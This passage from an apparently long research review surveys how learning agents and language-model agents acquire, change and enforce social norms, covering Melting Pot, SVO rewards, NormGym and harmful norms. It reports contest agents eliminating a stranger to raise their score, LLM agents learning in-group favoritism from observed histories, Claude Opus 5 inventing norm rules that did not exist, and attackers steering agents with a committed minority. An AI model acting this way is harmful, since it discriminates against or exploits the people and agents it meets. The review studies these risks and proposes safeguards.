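The prosocial agents did worse overall in 2021. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, two of the three prosocial learners did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training, but their scores with strangers were closer to random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. This risk of exploitation is the main objection to pairing unconditional cooperators with strangers.

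Clean Up was an exception, because only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Strangers can exploit an agent that cleans, but that agent may still get some apples. If nobody cleans, the whole group gets almost none.

Prosocial agents again did worse overall in the 2022 tests, but they did best in several substrates, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Commons Harvest. This reversed the earlier result for Stag Hunt. The researchers had changed the learning algorithms and added tests between the two evaluations, so we can't infer much about the reward alone from either ranking. The scores can also be misleading. In Coins, every learner appeared to do well because the random agent lost so much, but Agapiou and colleagues found that none had learned to cooperate.

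The main score also leaves out how prosocial agents affect other players' earnings. In the 2021 visitor tests, background players earned more on average when the visitors were prosocial. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, background players earned much more, though their earnings were slightly less equal. A designer whose agents will interact with people may care about this benefit even if the agents themselves earn less.

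### Good partners and good training partners

An agent with an SVO might be a good partner for strangers, or training with agents that have different SVOs might help another agent work with strangers. The closest evidence on the first claim, from the prosocial agents above, is mixed. The second claim has somewhat better support.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested the second claim. Their SVO reward is simpler than the one McKee and colleagues used in Cleanup:

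$$\hat{r}_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar{r}_{-i}\sin\theta$$

The angle θ sets how much the others' average reward counts relative to the agent's own, and there is no penalty for inequality. At 45° the two count equally, and at 60° the others' average counts about 1.7 times as much. At −15° the agent gains slightly when others lose.

The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers trained four agents together in each of three two-player games, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and then froze them as "SVO bots."
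2. They trained a new, selfish agent to earn as much as it could with these bots. Such an agent is called a best response.
3. They tested the new agent with Melting Pot's held-out strangers. These included steady cooperators and defectors, players that copied their partner's last move (tit-for-tat), and players that stopped cooperating for good after one or two defections.

In these games, agents gather green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection, and the mix they carry when they meet determines their payoffs. Selfish bots all carried similar mixes, while the SVO bots' mixes varied, and bots with higher SVO angles cooperated more. The researchers found similar variety in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward only the eater and others reward everyone else.

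In this Stag Hunt, the reward is 4 for hunting together, 0 for hunting alone and 2 for playing safe, so hunting is the better choice if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to hunt. Selfish bots learned to play safe, and a new agent trained with them played safe whatever its partner did. A new agent trained with SVO bots tended to hunt with partners that hunted and play safe with the others.

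The table shows that this adaptability did not always lead to higher scores with unfamiliar co-players. In the columns marked "and earlier versions," the agent also trained with copies of the bots saved partway through their training.

| Game | SVO bots | SVO bots and earlier versions | Selfish bots | Selfish bots and earlier versions | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
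| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 | 0.660 |

SVO bots were the best training partners only in Stag Hunt, where the lead over an ordinary selfish agent was 0.026. That lead could be due to chance, since there were three training runs and no error estimates for these scores. In Externality Mushrooms, meeting less skilled partners during training seems to have mattered more than meeting partners with different SVOs. The evidence that SVO bots can teach an agent to adapt is therefore stronger than the evidence that this raises its score. The researchers did not report how the SVO bots themselves performed with unfamiliar co-players.

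The method failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the SVO bots used as training partners, though varied, each either cooperated or defected regardless of what their partner did. Defecting earns more against both kinds, so the new agent learned always to defect. That is a poor policy with an unfamiliar tit-for-tat partner. The payoffs are the same as in the running example, so steady cooperation with that partner earns 3 at every meeting, while steady defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on.

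In their study of population diversity, McKee and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar co-players in four games. Agents from larger populations did better in Overcooked, a cooking game with a shared reward, and in Capture the Flag. Most of the gain came from the first few additional training partners. In Capture the Flag, the skill rating rose from 751 for agents that trained only with themselves to 936 for populations of two and 1,145 for populations of 16. Agents from larger populations did no better in Traffic Navigation or in HarvestPatch, the only social dilemma of the four. None of these tests varied SVOs, so they don't show whether training agents with a mix of SVOs would have helped.

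The HarvestPatch results also show why an agent's own earnings are a poor measure of its skill with strangers. Agents trained on a single map earned the most when they joined a group trained on thousands of maps, while agents trained on thousands earned the least when they joined a group trained on one. An agent's earnings may have depended more on how well the others looked after the apples than on what it did itself.

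### Learning when to cooperate

An agent can avoid exploitation by learning to cooperate only with partners that cooperate in return. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that selfish agents can learn such policies even in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each agent played 100-round games, half with another learning agent and half with simple programs drawn at random. Each program had its own chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, so many programs reacted to what the agent did. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had and had to work it out from the partner's moves. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms. When the researchers removed the programs, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents ended up defecting.

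Weis and colleagues explain this by training the agents in stages. An agent trained only with the programs learned to adapt to its partner within a game. This adaptation allowed a new agent to learn to "extort" it, inducing it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the reward. But when two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

This result is a good reply to the objection about exploitation, because the agents learned to cooperate without becoming unconditional cooperators. However, the agents that cooperated had trained in the same pool, so the result does not show that they would cooperate with learning agents from outside it. A stranger that has trained against a frozen copy of an agent could also still extort that agent.

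An agent can also adapt to a partner without reciprocating. In Chicken, the agents that Madhushani and colleagues trained with SVO bots tended to give way to defectors and exploit cooperators. This was the selfish best response, since defecting on a cooperator yields a reward of 5 instead of 3, and giving way to a defector yields 2 instead of 0. An agent that learns to recognize generous strangers may therefore exploit them.

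The problem is easier when partners share a goal. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) presents agents that infer what a partner is doing when they can see only part of the world. They had the highest average performance in three test worlds, including one from Melting Pot. This inference helps unfamiliar agents coordinate, but the tests don't measure what an agent does when it could gain by exploiting its partner.

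### Contests with held-out strangers

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition in four substrates, including Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest. In the final round, 8 of 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline across 51 unseen tests. The winning entry used rules that its designers had written for each substrate, rather than a learned policy. These rules included a way to tell its own teammates from strangers.

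High-scoring teams often left the strangers with low earnings. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory between themselves. They cooperated well with each other, and the contest's scoring did not penalize them for eliminating the stranger.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates each entry's abilities from the contest results. The top entries did especially well in tests that called for no prosocial ability, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. These estimates are tentative because they depend on labels for what each test demands, and some demands appeared in only a few tests.

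The next contest used agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five text-based settings, including one where friends choose a pub and another where workers decide whether to strike. All 25 teams built their agents on Gemma 2, and the average score in the unseen scenarios was 0.426 out of 1. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required agents to follow conventions, persuade others or discourage antisocial behavior.

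Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the scenarios available during development than in the final ones, and this finding is more likely to last. It suggests that designers can overfit an agent's instructions and code to familiar co-players even when the underlying model doesn't change.

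### Strangers with another norm

An agent with a norm-compliance reward may have the further problem of arriving with its old group's norm. The closest existing test is in Melting Pot's version of Allelopathic Harvest, where four visitors that prefer red berries join twelve strangers that tend to plant green.

The visitors do best to go along with this, even though a green berry is worth only half as much to them as a red one. If they insisted on planting a quarter of the field red, the field would produce 37.5 percent fewer berries than if it were all green. Even if the visitors ate every red berry and all the players ate the same number of berries, each visitor would earn an eighth less than in the all-green field.

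A CNM agent from a group that planted red might still resist. Its classifier learned whom to punish from the old group's sanctions, so it could label the green planters as wrongdoers, and the agent's policy would then tend to zap them. The agent might also keep planting red to avoid a punishment that the new group doesn't impose. A designer could let the agent keep learning instead of freezing its classifier, but CNM agents learn norms slowly. An agent with a fairness reward would have no learned judgment about whom to punish, but its policy could still include a habit of planting red.

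These are predictions, because Vinitsky and colleagues scored CNM agents only in the groups they trained in, and the Melting Pot baselines include no agents with a norm-compliance reward. The existing test also involves a convention more than a norm, because Agapiou and colleagues chose the strangers for what they planted, not for whom they punished. A visitor that plants red may therefore face no sanction. A better test would use strangers that punish red planters, and would compare CNM and selfish visitors from both red-planting and green-planting groups.

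## Tests of adaptation to new and changing expectations

An agent's habits can stop fitting its group for three reasons. Payoffs may change, for example because apples become worth more. The group may change its rule while every payoff stays the same. Or the agent may join a group whose rules were always different. In real life, these changes often happen together. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* mentions handshaking, which suddenly became inappropriate after the COVID-19 outbreak. The outbreak raised the risk of infection from shaking hands, and the rule changed in response.

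The table shows how each kind of intrinsic reward responds.

| What changes | Fairness reward | Norm-compliance reward |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Changes as soon as the agents' earnings do | Stays the same until the group's sanctions or behavior change |
| The group's rule | Changes only if the new rule affects who earns what | Changes if the agent is still learning the norm |
| The agent's group | Applies at once to the new group's earnings | Follows the old group's norm until the agent learns the new one |

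An agent with a fairness reward can learn a new rule only through fines, changed earnings or changes in how others behave. Once training stops, agents with fairness rewards and agents with norm-compliance rewards can adapt only in ways their policies have already learned.

The end of an old rule is harder to notice than the start of a new one. An agent that breaks a new rule gets fined, but one that has learned to obey an old rule gets no signal when the fines stop, because it already avoids the behavior that was fined. It can find out only by breaking the rule or by seeing others break it without punishment.

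### When payoffs change

Suppose every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma doubles. Defecting on a cooperator now earns an agent 4 more instead of 2, but it also creates a gap of 10 instead of 5, so a guilt weight of 0.4 is still enough to prevent it. A fixed norm penalty would have to rise from 2 to 4. The weight on a social value orientation (SVO) would also have to double, because its angle depends only on the ratio between the players' earnings.

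In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) changed the size of all agents' rewards during training. In different experiments the rewards grew steadily, decayed, jumped in steps or fluctuated, but the games remained social dilemmas. In Coins, inequity-averse agents with the weights from Hughes and colleagues never did better than agents with no social reward.

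The researchers blame the methods' reliance on preset values, but this can't fully explain why inequity aversion failed, because its penalties grow and shrink with the rewards. The weights were probably wrong from the start. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator in a single round is worthwhile only if the guilt weight is at least 1/3, and the agents' weight was 0.05. The agents also failed to cooperate in that game before any payoff changed.

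MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, provides better evidence that fixed incentives are fragile. It did well under constant rewards, but cooperation fell sharply under nearly every kind of change. A norm penalty of fixed size would probably have the same weakness.

The researchers' own method, DRIVE, recalculates incentives from current rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward, and both agents adjust their rewards by the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated exploitation leads the exploiter and the victim to swap payoffs. In the running example, exploiting a cooperator then yields 0 and being exploited yields 5, so cooperation is always better. DRIVE maintained cooperation under all four kinds of change, apart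 from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. However, it requires agents to report their rewards truthfully.

Norms can make people's behavior less sensitive to payoffs. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes experiments in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Each person received 100 points per round, and the group had to spend 300 to remove the risk of losing their remaining points. If the others have spent 250, spending the last 50 is worthwhile for a player only if the risk is at least 50 percent. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports that higher risk led to stronger norms, which eroded less when the risk changed.

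### When an old norm outlasts its payoffs

The same resistance can keep a group following a norm that no longer benefits anyone. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied this with 1,020 people in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, the experimenters paired members at random, and each member chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, and every group settled on it. Members' payoffs then changed at random times, so that more and more of them earned more from green, until green was better for everyone.

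Members who chose different colors both paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group chose the other color. Suppose a share $q$ of the group chooses green, and the penalty is $p$ times the share on the other side. A person who chooses green then loses $p(1-q)^2$ on average, because $1-q$ is both her chance of a mismatch and the share that sets the penalty. Choosing blue loses $pq^2$, plus the benefit $b$ that she would have gained from green. Green is better when

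$$q > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{2p}$$

The researchers' tipping threshold is the share choosing green above which people do better by switching, even if they think their own choice will influence nobody. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would reach the threshold on their own if it was below about 35 percent, because a few people would switch early in the hope of speeding up the change.

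| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Standard, with a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

When members could set the penalty, they raised it over time, which made change harder. People who had just lost a lot from mismatches were especially likely to raise it. A poll helped without changing any payoff, presumably because it gave members reason to expect others to switch. Faster information about what others were choosing did not help much. Only one group in six switched, and the researchers suggest that potential leaders of the change soon saw that most others were still choosing blue.

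The formula also suggests that a norm-compliance reward could slow change among artificial agents. If each agent loses $φ$ for breaking the blue norm, the benefit of switching falls from $b$ to $b - φ$. If $φ$ is about a quarter of $p$, the threshold would rise from 30 to 43 percent, a level at which no group of people switched without help. An agent without this penalty would switch sooner, though losses from mismatches would still delay the switch.

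### When the group changes its rule

CNM agents could in principle adapt to a changing rule. If the group began to punish different behavior, the classifier's training data would change, and so would the agents' rewards for sanctioning. The agents would change their own behavior later, after being punished themselves.

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps, roughly a ninth of the training time in Allelopathic Harvest. To test whether this was necessary, they kept training it in ten runs of Clean Up with Startup Problem. The group's reward rose sharply early on but soon fell.

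The researchers suggest two possible causes but could not determine which was responsible. One is the mislabeling described earlier. Agents stop free-riding within about the first 100 million steps, and if they don't reduce their zapping as quickly, the stray zaps train the classifier to mark cooperators for punishment. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. Once free-riding is rare, the classifier gets few examples of it and may stop recognizing it, so free-riding can return.

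The classifier's outputs during the decline could help distinguish mislabeling from forgetting. Mislabeling would make it flag agents that clean, while forgetting would make it stop flagging agents that don't. The two problems also need different remedies. Training on stored examples would reduce forgetting, but those examples reflect the old norm and would slow the agent's adjustment to a new one.

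The stable version of CNM therefore can't track a rule that changes after the freeze, and its intrinsic reward still favors punishing whatever the group punished before.

An agent that never stops learning can also be slow to change if it gives old and new evidence equal weight. In the earlier apple example with Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian agents, suppose an agent has seen co-players leave a neighbor's apple alone 100 times. The group then drops the rule, and members start eating such apples 73 percent of the time, the rate the model predicts without a rule. The agent would need about 500 more observations, on average, before its belief in the rule fell below 95 percent, the threshold for obeying it. A designer could shorten this delay by giving older observations less weight, but the agent would then be more likely to abandon a rule after a few violations.

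Language-model agents with short memories can change much faster. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and had each pick a single letter as a name. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. In most experiments, each agent could see only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Groups of 24 nevertheless settled on one name, usually within about 15 rounds.

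The researchers then took groups that had agreed on a name and added committed agents, which always used a different one. Both names earned the same reward, so only the behavior of others had changed. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent. This share depended on the model and on which name the group had started with, because groups tended to favor one name even when individual agents had no initial preference. With one model, groups that had agreed on the less favored name abandoned it without any committed agents.

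The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these thresholds may not apply to current ones. They may not apply to social dilemmas either, because matching others was in each agent's own interest in these experiments. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25 percent, but thresholds varied so widely among language models that a designer can't assume the same figure for artificial agents. Ashery and colleagues also warn that attackers could use a committed minority to impose a norm. An agent that adapts quickly to real changes in its group may be easy to mislead this way.

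### When the agent joins a new group

NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, puts a newcomer in a group that follows one of 50 arbitrary norms. These are of four kinds:

- **Access:** for example, nobody may leave by the bottom door.
- **Procedure:** for example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination:** for example, the line at the counter must zigzag.
- **Allocation:** for example, each of three groups has its own seating area.

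The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with other agents controlled by a planning program. When any agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm and earns 10 for reaching a goal, such as a seat or an exit. A language-model newcomer writes down its guess at the norm and can revise it after every step.

The researchers then fix that belief and give the newcomer six new tasks, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a library or a bank. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't comply by accident while heading straight for its goals. The newcomer achieves joint success if it reaches both goals without any violations.

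| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best reinforcement learner | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The main difficulty was learning the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed it when told what it was. Claude Opus 5 reached 96 percent of its goals in the café but often broke the norm while doing so. The best human performance on each of 25 norms averaged 88 percent, which shows that people can solve the tasks but does not show how well a typical person would do.

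The reinforcement learners had no intrinsic reward for following norms. They could see the red marks, but a sanction affected an agent's reward only when that agent received it. Each norm had its own agent, trained for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, these agents reached nearly all their goals in the café but rarely followed the norms. With penalties, they mostly learned to avoid sanctions by staying put. They waited on about 55 percent of steps and, in about a fifth of the tests, did nothing but wait.

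This is limited evidence that penalties alone are a poor way to teach an unfamiliar norm. Each type of network had only one training run per norm, and a million steps is short compared with the billion in Köster and colleagues' berry world. The benchmark also did not include agents with a fairness reward or CNM.

### Learning from what happens to others

In NormGym, the stronger language models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and little after that, although the models kept breaking the norm. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty but dropped the belief only after it received a penalty itself.

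The models' final beliefs also included rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 percent had no basis in the norm, and another 29 percent only repeated the task instructions. An agent can still succeed if the extra rules don't stop it from reaching its goals.

Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether others' actions broke the norm. Its joint success rate on new norms of the same kind rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

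The people in the NormGym study mostly said they learned by watching others, or from both watching others and their own mistakes. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, found that people also learn how to punish by watching others. They asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 norm violations, such as swearing at a daycare. Participants could choose to do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid them or make a derogatory remark.

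Participants then guessed how other people had reacted to 22 different violations and saw the real answers. The researchers had selected these answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment. Afterward, participants answered the original 17 questions again. Among those who had mostly seen gossip, the estimated chance of choosing gossip for a violation of average severity rose from 2.6 to 6.0 percent. It rose by only about 1 percentage point in the other two groups.

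The effects were smaller for avoidance and confrontation, which rose by 1.4 and 0.6 points among participants who had mostly seen those reactions. Each increase was significantly larger than the change in one comparison group but not the other. Punishment of all kinds became more common, but the study had no group that answered twice without seeing others' reactions, so repeating the questions could explain part of this rise. The choices were also hypothetical, and 293 of the participants were women.

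The participants applied what they saw to violations they had not seen anyone punish. On average, though, their ratings of how inappropriate the violations were did not change. They seem to have learned how their group reacts without changing their view of what is wrong. CNM can't separate a group's reactions from judgments of what is wrong, because it treats whatever the group punishes as disapproved.

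### Testing a change of rule

NormGym's norms stay fixed throughout each test, so the benchmark measures how well an agent adapts when it joins a new group, not when an existing group's norms change. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than those in the table, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

Researchers could adapt the benchmark by either introducing a prohibition or ending one after 100 steps. The end of a prohibition would probably be harder for the study's models to detect, because the main evidence would be other agents doing the formerly forbidden thing without a penalty, and the models made little use of such evidence. The same test could compare CNM agents with frozen classifiers, CNM agents with unfrozen classifiers, and inequity-averse agents that continue to learn from fines.

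## Harmful and unjust norms

A norm-compliance reward does not depend on whether the norm is good. An agent with this reward learns to fine whatever its group fines, whether that is any agent taking more than its share or one kind of agent using the best patch. Critics can therefore object that such an agent would enforce discrimination as readily as fair sharing. The strength of this objection depends on whether groups sustain norms that harm them and whether adding the agent makes those norms last longer.

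### How punishment can sustain a useless rule

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, gave the standard theoretical argument that punishment can sustain harmful norms as well as cooperation. In their model, as Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, group members punish anyone who breaks the rule and anyone who obeys it but does not punish.

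Suppose a large group requires each member to throw away one apple a day, which helps nobody. If everyone else enforces the rule, a member who refuses loses 2 in fines, and one who complies but never punishes loses 0.2. The payoffs follow a formula in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (Fowler, 2005).

| What one member does | Payoff when everyone else complies and punishes |
|---|---|
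| Complies and punishes | −1 |
| Complies but does not punish | −1.2 |
| Refuses | −2 |

No member gains by changing alone, although every member would get 0 if the rule disappeared. The rule's effect on the group doesn't change this result, because any good or harm from throwing away apples would raise or lower all three payoffs by almost the same amount. The rule is stable as long as the fine for refusing is larger than what a member loses by complying.

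This explains how a bad norm can last but not how it starts. A lone enforcer in a group that ignores the rule would lose an apple and also lose reward by punishing everyone else. A bad norm must therefore start some other way, such as by accident, through a powerful minority, or at a time when the rule was useful.

Fowler disputes the conclusion that punishment can sustain any norm. In his model, members can leave the shared activity and earn a fixed amount alone, so punishers survive only if the group earns its members more than that. Members would leave a group that did nothing but throw away apples. But if they gained 2 from working together and would earn 0.5 alone, they would still stay under a rule that made them throw away apples and left each with 1. Being able to leave therefore limits how bad a norm can get but does not rule out bad norms. Agents in Cleanup or Allelopathic Harvest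 cannot leave, so this limit does not apply to them.

Krasnow and colleagues doubt a different assumption, that real people punish those who fail to punish. This objection is less relevant to a CNM agent, which receives an intrinsic reward for each sanction that fits the group's pattern and so has a reason to punish even if nobody would penalize it for abstaining. Language-model agents may also come to punish non-punishers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulations in which such agents formed norms about punishing non-punishers just by talking to one another.

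### People who punish others for not wasting money

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would enforce a destructive norm. They changed the usual public goods game so that contributing made the group poorer. In each of 20 rounds, four players each received 30 units and could put up to 20 into a common account. Each contributed unit returned 0.2 to each player, or 0.8 in total. In half the groups, players could also pay 1 unit to deduct 3 from another player.

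Players contributed an average of 3.4 units per round when they could punish and 0.7 when they could not. In another version, where contributions neither helped nor harmed the group, the averages were 5.6 and 1.6. People who contributed more than their co-players did most of the punishing, and those who contributed less received most of it. The experimenters reshuffled players' labels every round, so the punishment was probably not revenge for earlier fines.

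In the destructive version, punishment lowered earnings by 10.8 units per player over the whole game, not counting the fines themselves. This is small compared with the 600 units each player received. The fines destroyed more on average, about 39 units per player, since groups assigned a mean of 39 penalty points in the first 19 rounds and each point destroyed 4 units. A few very punitive groups raised this mean, and the median was only 12 points.

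To find out whether a norm was involved, Abbink and colleagues asked 115 other people how appropriate each contribution was, paying them to match the most common answer, as Krupka and Weber had. More than half rated contributing nothing "very inappropriate," even though it was best for the group. Before rating, some of them saw the record of a real group that could punish. The more punishment they saw, the more inappropriate they considered it to contribute nothing (a rank correlation of 0.67 among 30 people). This is consistent with people learning norms from sanctions, although the groups that punished more may have differed in other ways.

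The experiment doesn't show that people will enforce every rule. Contributing usually helps others, and the players may have applied a rule that works well elsewhere. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* argues that bystanders punish people for defecting, not for breaking with what their group does. On that view, Abbink and colleagues' players punished what looked like defection and might not have punished someone for keeping an apple.

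Replacing punishment with praise would not necessarily help. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) also used a public goods game with inefficient contributions, and found that players contributed more when they could reward one another.

### How an agent could make a bad norm last

Vinitsky and colleagues warn that there may be games in which CNM would select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for social scientists modeling real societies, which have many such norms, but it is a risk for designers. Their simulations produced a mild case, the fields planted with a berry color that no agent prefers, but did not test norms that single out some agents for worse treatment.

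An agent could prolong such a norm in three steps, the first of which is learning from biased sanctions. Suppose some agents in a group of ten have a permanent mark. One member zaps marked agents at 30 percent of its opportunities and the other nine never do, for an average of 3 percent. All ten zap unmarked agents 1 percent of the time. As in the earlier example of gray and red agents, an ideal CNM classifier trained on these rates would label marked agents as disapproved and the rest as approved, provided agents meet both kinds equally often. Because of one member's prejudice, all ten would then receive an intrinsic reward for zapping marked agents.

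In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, a gray agent can avoid punishment by planting or cleaning, and zaps can then become less frequent. An agent punished for a permanent mark could not comply, so it would keep getting zapped, and those zaps would keep giving the classifier examples. A discriminatory norm might therefore last longer under CNM than a norm against free-riding.

The agent also adds its own sanctions, which can revive a rule that most people have stopped enforcing. If only 8 of 20 people still enforce the apple rule, a person who refuses saves an apple worth 1 and expects to lose 2 × 8/20, or 0.8, in fines. Refusing is now worthwhile, so the rule should fade. But if five CNM agents join and learn to punish refusers, 13 of the 25 members enforce the rule. The expected fine rises to 1.04, and people do better to comply again.

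Finally, sanctions can silence the dissent that would have changed the norm. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because they think everyone else supports it. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation. Opponents who kept quiet helped the practice continue. A robot that learned from such a community's behavior would learn a norm that many of its members rejected, and the robot's compliance would look like further evidence of support.

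People who start to change a norm also look like violators at first. The robot paper gives the example of office dress. Twenty years before the paper appeared, most people would have thought that someone who came to work in casual clothes had misread what was expected. A robot that treats early dissenters as violators reacts too slowly to the change and may discourage others from joining them, but a robot that treats every violation as the start of a change will abandon norms that people still want.

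No experiment has traced all three steps in one group. The classifier arithmetic follows from CNM's design, the apple example assumes that people respond to expected fines, and the last step is based on studies that included only people.

### Language-model agents that learn to favor their own group

Recent work with language models provides direct evidence that agents can learn discrimination from a group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two teams with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. The agents spent ten rounds dividing points between members of both teams. Each then made separate one-off decisions in which it could also keep points for itself.

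Team names alone led agents to give their own side about 2 more points out of 10. For 11 of 15 OpenAI models, seeing the earlier rounds added roughly another 3.5 to 8 points. Agents also favored members of their own team they had never met.

Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When the agents' team had treated both sides equally, favoritism fell to about zero. When it had favored the other side, the agents did too. This happened with all fifteen models, which is strong evidence that the agents were following observed behavior rather than a fixed loyalty to a team. An individual's record could override the team's history. When a teammate had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven models favored the outsider, while the four smallest still favored the teammate.

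The newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 seemed fairer at first, dividing points almost evenly after playing the ten rounds themselves. But GPT-6 Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of polarized teams. A group of such agents may never develop favoritism, but an agent that joins a biased group could still pick it up. Testing a model only with copies of itself would miss this risk.

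These agents had no explicit norm-compliance reward, so conformity can also come from a model's ordinary training. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes following others to be accepted from following them because they may know the right answer. Better information might correct an agent that conforms because others may be right, but it would do little for one that conforms to be accepted.

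Punishment may work differently among language models than in Boyd and Richerson's theory. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Such punishment might therefore fail to sustain norms among these agents, whether the norms are bad or good.

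### Proposed safeguards

A designer could stop an agent from enforcing a norm that lowers the group's total earnings, or one that makes earnings less equal, but each check misses some harmful or unjust norms.

| Norm | Lowers total earnings? | Makes earnings less equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 20 units in Abbink and colleagues' destructive game | Yes | No |
| The same two of five agents do all the cleaning | No | Yes |
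| Two kinds of agent must use separate, equally good orchards | No | No |

Using both checks would stop an agent from enforcing the first two norms. It would stop the agent from enforcing the third only if the designer also rejected norms that do no measurable good, and that would rule out every harmless arbitrary rule too.

The agent also has to estimate what would happen without the norm, and to judge the norm by its long-run effects. In Köster and colleagues' berry world, the taboo on the poisonous berry looks pointless until an agent has learned how the poison works, so an agent that checked only short-term earnings would discard the rule that protects the group. Checking each sanction separately would be even worse, because punishment nearly always lowers total earnings at first. As Abbink and colleagues point out, an agent that punished only when doing so was efficient could never punish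 at all.

How the designer combines the rewards matters too. If an agent gains 1 for an approved sanction and loses 0.5 because the sanction is unfair, it still gains 0.5 by sanctioning. Letting fairness veto unfair sanctions avoids this. Alcaraz's taxi uses a similar ordering, considering reward only after minimizing violations. In the closest experiment, agents learned norms while giving priority to the worst-off, and their groups used cooperative norms more often. Those agents developed their own norms, so the result doesn't show that they would resist a harmful norm already in place.

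If the five agents who joined the apple-wasting group complied but never punished, only 8 of the 25 members would be enforcers. The expected fine for refusing would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, which makes dissent easier. Complying without punishing is a simple safeguard, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents already work this way.

But it weakens good norms by the same amount, and the agents' compliance could still mislead people about how popular the rule is. The group may also fine agents that don't punish. When a norm requires members to refuse someone help or access, complying is itself harmful.

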